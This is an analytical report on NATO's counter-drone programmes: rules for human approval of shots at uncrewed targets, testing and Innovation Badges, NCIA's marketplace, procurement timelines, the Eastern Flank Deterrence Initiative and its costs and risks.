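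### A different rule for uncrewed targets?

There are good reasons to allow more automation against drones than against people, because nobody is on board, a drone cannot surrender, and the defenders may have only seconds to act. Warships already have guns that can engage incoming missiles automatically while a person supervises. Germany's constitutional court made a similar distinction between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in 2006. It rejected a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers, but found that shooting down an uncrewed aircraft would not violate human dignity.

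The rule would apply to whatever the software labelled a drone, but the system has only a track and a probability and cannot confirm that the target is uncrewed. A missile approaching a warship at twice the speed of sound resembles almost nothing else, whereas a Shahed flies at about the speed of a light aircraft and could be mistaken for one.

The delay caused by human approval depends on the number of drones. If an operator needs 15 seconds to approve a shot, a Shahed flies about 750 metres in that time. Latvia usually faces drones singly or in small groups, so it would gain very little by removing the operator. But if 50 drones arrive together and one operator approves each shot in turn, the last approval comes after 12 and a half minutes, when a Shahed has flown nearly 39 km. Requiring a separate decision for each drone would then make the defence fail.

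A sensible rule would let a person authorise a defended zone instead of each shot, but only in a large attack and under conditions that do not depend on the drone classifier. The authorities would first have to close the airspace to civil traffic and account for friendly aircraft. The zone should lie over fields, forest or water wherever possible, and the authorisation should expire within minutes. A supervisor would watch throughout and be able to stop the firing. Outside a large attack, when a single unidentified drone appears and private aircraft are flying nearby, there is still a strong case for having a person decide on each shot, even though the target may have nobody on board.

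## How would a tested system reach the eastern flank?

After a product succeeds at FUSE, a government usually still has to choose it, pay for it and find soldiers to run it, because success there does not automatically lead to a contract. NATO has been trying to speed up this process since June 2025, when its leaders approved the Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague.

The plan aims to get new military technology to member countries within 24 months. Traditional procurement takes closer to a decade, according to UK Defence Journal. When the journal asked in February 2026 whether two years was too slow for drones, NATO acknowledged that it sometimes was, and said countries could buy ready-made commercial products within six to nine months.

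If the target period were counted from FUSE, a product first shown there could arrive as late as October 2028 and still meet the target, but NATO wants an initial counter-drone capability on the eastern flank in 2027. A ready-made product could arrive between April and July 2027.

### From use case to badge

NATO usually gets its members to agree on detailed requirements before anyone buys. For drone defences, it now describes a problem and asks companies which of their existing products might solve it. Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool* (2026) explains that NATO drew up nine use cases by combining three tasks (defending a point, an area or a border) with three kinds of equipment (static, transportable and fully mobile). For example, a radar and interceptors in a container, guarding a temporary camp, would be a transportable point defence.

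NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025) gives some of the technical conditions. No more than four people should be needed to set up a transportable system within an hour, a mobile system must work while its vehicle is moving, and a static system must monitor around the clock.

The next step is a test at a range such as Sēlija. NATO is adapting a European civilian standard for testing counter-drone equipment, with help from Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia. Observers from one range are supposed to attend tests at another, so that a pass in Latvia means the same as a pass in Italy.

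A system that does well in testing can receive an Innovation Badge. A NATO official told UK Defence Journal that the badge is a trusted party's assurance that the system performs as described, "not a certification". He compared it to the Common Criteria in information security, under which a laboratory checks one version of a product. The badge likewise applies to one configuration, so a significant change requires a new test. In May 2026, NATO and its members were still negotiating which changes count as significant.

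NATO expected to award the first pilot badges in September 2026. It is unclear whether it did. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) summarises NATO's announcement of 5 November and does not mention badges, although they would have been an obvious way to recommend the systems on sale.

### The marketplace

NCIA runs the marketplace that opened that day, a catalogue of 16 systems from five companies: Alta Ares of France, Quantum Systems of Germany, OSL of Britain, and the American firms Axon and Northrop Grumman. Member countries can buy or lease a system without holding another tender, because the companies have already competed for their places.

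NATO had planned to offer 18 systems, two for each use case. One would be the best value for money and the other the cheapest that met the technical conditions. By the launch, NCIA was describing the choice through four scenarios. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) lists them as a single site such as a command post, an area up to 3 km across, a 20 km stretch of border, and a convoy up to 300 metres long moving at up to 50 km/h.

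The equipment costs up to $28 million (nearly €25 million), according to Lrytas' *NATO pristato platformą, skirtą padėti narėms sustiprinti antidroninę gynybą* (2026). These are complete systems with sensors, command software and some means of stopping a drone, so the price isn't comparable with that of a single interceptor.

Many products at FUSE could not go straight into this catalogue, because NCIA's notice accepts only systems that allied forces already use in operations and explicitly excludes prototypes. The rule protects buyers from products that work only while the manufacturer's engineers are present. However, Admiral Vandier wanted FUSE to attract young companies with unfinished ideas. Such a company would first have to find a customer willing to take a risk, or get its technology built into somebody else's system. Alta Ares has partly taken the second route by agreeing in August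 to put its guidance and command software into an interceptor made by the Ukrainian company General Cherry, according to Nexithon Technologies' *A 2024 Startup Took Six of NATO's Sixteen Counter-Drone Lots* (2026), an article on an investment website.

Even this fast route ran late. In its first notice, in October 2025, NCIA expected to award the contracts on 30 January 2026. By December it expected to award them on 30 June, and the catalogue opened just over nine months after the January date. That was a year after the first notice, which is still quick by NATO's standards.

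### What "procurement in one day" leaves out

The phrase in Cazalet's headline makes sense if it refers to placing an order. NCIA and the companies have signed framework contracts, which fix the general terms in advance, so a country that knows what it wants and has the money could in principle sign quickly. NCIA's 2025 notice described a slower process, in which companies would have about two weeks to answer a request for a quotation.

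The notice is also blunt about what a framework contract does not do. Signing one delivers no equipment, commits no money and guarantees the company no work. All of that depends on later orders, and the rest of the journey takes much longer than a day:

| Step | Likely time | Part of the "one day"? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what is needed and find the money | Weeks to years, depending on the country | No |
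| Place the order | One day at best | Yes |
| Deliver the system | 90 days, according to NATO | No |
| Train instructors, then crews | About 20 days for a course | No |
| Connect it to national and NATO command systems | No published figure | No |
| Maintain and update it | Its whole working life | No |

The 90-day figure comes from Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, whom Nexithon Technologies cites. The 20-day course length comes from Poland. *JIATF-401 Drone Defense Marketplace broadens allied access to counter-drone capabilities* (Scher, 2026) reports that 20 Polish, Romanian and American students there, most of whom had never worked with military drones, learned in 20 days to teach others to use a counter-drone system, and finished by destroying a jet-powered drone. If instructors start their course when the equipment arrives on day 90, and crews then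 take a course of the same length, the first crew is ready about 130 days after the order. A country could save time by training on borrowed equipment during the wait.

Connecting the system could take longer than either. NCIA's notice gives two examples of suitable standards for mobile systems: SAPIENT, which lets sensors and command software from different makers exchange detections, and JREAP-C, which carries military data-link messages over ordinary computer networks. Even if a system supports a suitable standard, someone still has to decide who should receive its data. According to UK Defence Journal, a competition at SHAPE produced a promising idea for sending local reports of drones to a command system like Maven, but in May NATO had still not decided whether to process such information locally or at a higher command, or where its own responsibility ends and a country's begins.

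Countries that are unsure can lease first. Palestini spoke of one- or two-month trials in May and six-month trials by the autumn. Six months is much better because it can include a Baltic winter. Leasing also suits equipment that goes out of date. For example, if a year's lease costs 30 per cent of the purchase price, leasing is cheaper for a country that expects to replace the system within about three years. But under NCIA's lease option the supplier still owns the equipment, and a government would need to know before a war whether the supplier's technicians will stay.

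### The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, which NATO's land command is developing with the US Army, would connect many of the separate systems sold through the marketplace. TechRadar reported in August 2026 that the plan is to place sensors and drones along 3,500 km of NATO's border with Russia and Belarus and link them to satellites and national information systems through a shared data backbone.

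The US Army calls the result a "kill web". In the older "kill chain", a report passes through a fixed series of steps to one weapon. In a web, any suitable sensor can send target data to any suitable weapon, so losing one radar or command post would not necessarily stop the defence. TechRadar cites the destruction of an Iranian Shahed drone in Kuwait as proof that the model works in combat, but one interception by American forces is weak evidence for a network that would have to connect many countries' equipment and reconcile their secrecy rules. The cross-border test planned for the end of 2026 is more relevant.

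The aim for 2027 is initial operational capability, which normally means that the first units can use a system in a basic form. Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, reports this aim for counter-drone operations only. The wider plan, including strikes on ground targets, could take much longer. Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun of the land command said on 3 December that developers had completed a milestone for the common platform. Teige, who reports his remarks, does not name the milestone or the seven countries in the first group with Latvia.

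As a rough estimate, covering 3,500 km would take 175 systems if each covered 20 km, as in the marketplace's border scenario. At $28 million each, they would cost $4.9 billion. They would need 3,500 operators, assuming four people on duty at each system and five people to fill each post around the clock. The systems would form a single line, with nothing behind it to stop drones that got through.

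### Funded, ordered or planned

By early December 2026 there was far more intention than equipment:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Over $40 billion for drone defence in five years | Pledged by the allies in July |
| €3.1 million for trying out catalogue systems | Allocated |
| The 16 systems in NATO's marketplace | Framework contracts signed; no orders by 27 November, according to Nexithon Technologies |
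| Interceptor teams on Latvia's border | Deployment announced in May |
| Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative | In development; initial counter-drone capability planned for 2027 |

The $40 billion from NATO's Drone Edge declaration is national spending, so each government will decide how to use its share, and some of the money may already have been in their budgets. The testing fund is about an eighth of the price of the most expensive equipment in the catalogue and is enough for a few short leases.

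Latvia's border teams are the clearest case of equipment reaching soldiers, and they didn't need the marketplace. In late May, less than three weeks after the explosion at the Rēzekne oil depot, a Latvian officer said the teams would deploy within days with locally made interceptors (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border*). Origin Robotics, one of the teams' two suppliers, had delivered its first interceptors in January. A government that already has a contract and a local manufacturer can evidently move faster than NATO's procedures.

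### Badges that go out of date

Palestini told Defense News that drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025. NATO wants a test campaign about every six weeks, but the plan for Sēlija in 2026 was one every two months. At Ukraine's pace, tactics would change three or four times between the Sēlija campaigns, and at least 26 times during one of the marketplace's 18-month framework contracts. NCIA originally planned one-year contracts so that newer products could compete sooner.

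A strict rule on retesting would leave most products without a valid badge most of the time, while a loose one would let companies sell untested software under a badge awarded to an earlier version. NATO could avoid much of this problem by keeping recordings from earlier tests. A company that changed its recognition software could run the new version on the same radar and camera data within hours, and only changes to the airframe, warhead or final approach would need new flights. The ranges would have to keep adding recordings, however, because old ones cannot show how a system copes with a new Russian tactic.

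### Several shops for the same goods

NATO's marketplace has competitors, including one inside NATO. The alliance's support and procurement agency has set up five framework contracts for tactical and deployable counter-drone systems, Unmanned Airspace reports. The US Army has another marketplace. In June, nine allies signed a letter of intent to cooperate on it, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *USA concluded agreements on countermeasures against drones with nine NATO countries*. They included Poland and Lithuania, but not Latvia, Estonia, Finland or Romania. Neighbours such as Lithuania and Latvia could therefore easily end up buying through different marketplaces.

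Each country has traditionally bought its drone defences separately, over years, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Expands C-UAS Marketplace at Eurosatory*. Buying separately is expensive because, by an old rule of thumb from aircraft production, the cost of each unit falls by perhaps 15 per cent whenever total output doubles. If eight countries each order 500 interceptors of the same design instead of eight different ones, its maker builds 4,000 rather than 500. Output doubles three times, so the last units cost about 39 per cent less than the 500th.

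Buying more than one interceptor design is worth some extra cost, because a Russian countermeasure that defeats one design may not defeat another. Common data standards make this easier, since countries can buy different interceptors and still share tracking data. Eight countries could reasonably choose two or three designs between them, though a separate design for each country would be wasteful.

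### Factories, crews and planners

Alta Ares and the missile maker MBDA plan to produce several hundred interceptors a month from early 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies. If each of the 175 border systems kept 200 interceptors, the initial stock would be 35,000. A factory making 300 a month would take almost ten years to supply it. In 2025, however, Ukraine made nearly three times as many as the 35,000 required. Supply therefore depends less on the world's manufacturing capacity than on whether NATO countries will buy Ukrainian designs and whether Ukraine can spare the interceptors. Interceptors fast enough to catch jet drones will probably be harder to stockpile.

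Training enough crews is a similar problem. If 20 instructors each taught five people per 20-day course, training 3,500 operators would take 35 courses, or nearly two years. Training would go much faster if the best students became instructors, which was the idea behind the course in Poland. Armies also have to retain the operators they train, and soldiers who can fly and repair drones have good job prospects in civilian life.

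NATO's own way of working may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Its defence planning process sets targets for members in a four-year cycle, but a drone can become obsolete within months. The official who spoke to UK Defence Journal said that NATO had "a very easy life working with industry" and found it harder to change how its own institutions worked. Planners can reduce the mismatch by defining the target as a result, such as stopping 50 drones an hour over a port, and choosing the equipment later. That only works if someone measures the result, which requires tests at the ranges.

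### Would it deter Russia?

Supporters hope that the initiative will deter Russia as well as stop its drones. This would be deterrence by denial, which means persuading an opponent that an attack would fail. It cannot prevent stray drones, since nobody decides to send those over NATO territory, but it is more plausible against deliberate probes. If Poland had quickly shot down every drone in September 2025 with cheap interceptors, Russia would have gained less from sending them. Still, Ukraine now stops most of the drones Russia launches, and Russia has responded with faster ones. Russia may be easier to deter where it is not already at war, but nobody can demonstrate this in a trial.

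The case for savings is stronger, because countries can pool their orders as well as share sensors. The U.S. Army argues that pooling lets proven products be made in larger runs, so that no single country or company carries the whole burden.

NATO may come to depend on a few suppliers. Axon has framework contracts with both NATO agencies, and Northrop Grumman's software already links the air defences of the three Baltic states. A photograph in NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* shows that Palantir, which supplies Maven, was also one of three companies that signed contracts in July to modernise NATO's air command system. NATO can reply that the two agencies have contracts with nine counter-drone companies, most of them European, and that it will hold new competitions regularly. That answers the concern well for interceptors, which a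 country can replace when stocks run out, but less well for command software, because replacing it means retraining every crew and reconnecting every sensor. Governments would be wise to insist on owning their data and being able to export it in a common format.

Another objection is the risk of escalation. None of the shoot-downs since September 2025 has led to fighting between NATO and Russia, and destroying an uncrewed aircraft over one's own territory kills no crew. The danger grows if the same network also directs strikes across the border, because Russia could not easily tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack, and a false track would reach the people responsible for both defence and strikes. NATO can reply that the ability to hit launch sites is part of deterrence, and that only shooting down drones is a losing strategy in a long war. Even so, it could build the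 counter-drone part first and keep the authority to strike separate, which is compatible with the 2027 goal.

Money spent on drones also can't be spent on other defences. The three cruise missiles that landed in Poland in November would have outrun most cheap interceptors, and only expensive air defence could have stopped them reliably. The trade-off is small for the alliance, since $40 billion over five years is less than 1 per cent of what its members spend on defence. It is much larger for Latvia, which would need 23 systems to cover its roughly 457 km of border with Russia and Belarus. At €25 million each, they would cost €575 million, more than a quarter of its annual defence budget of a little over €2 billion. Latvia therefore has good reason to start with cheaper sensors and a few mobile teams, and to ask its allies to share the cost of anything that also gives them warning.
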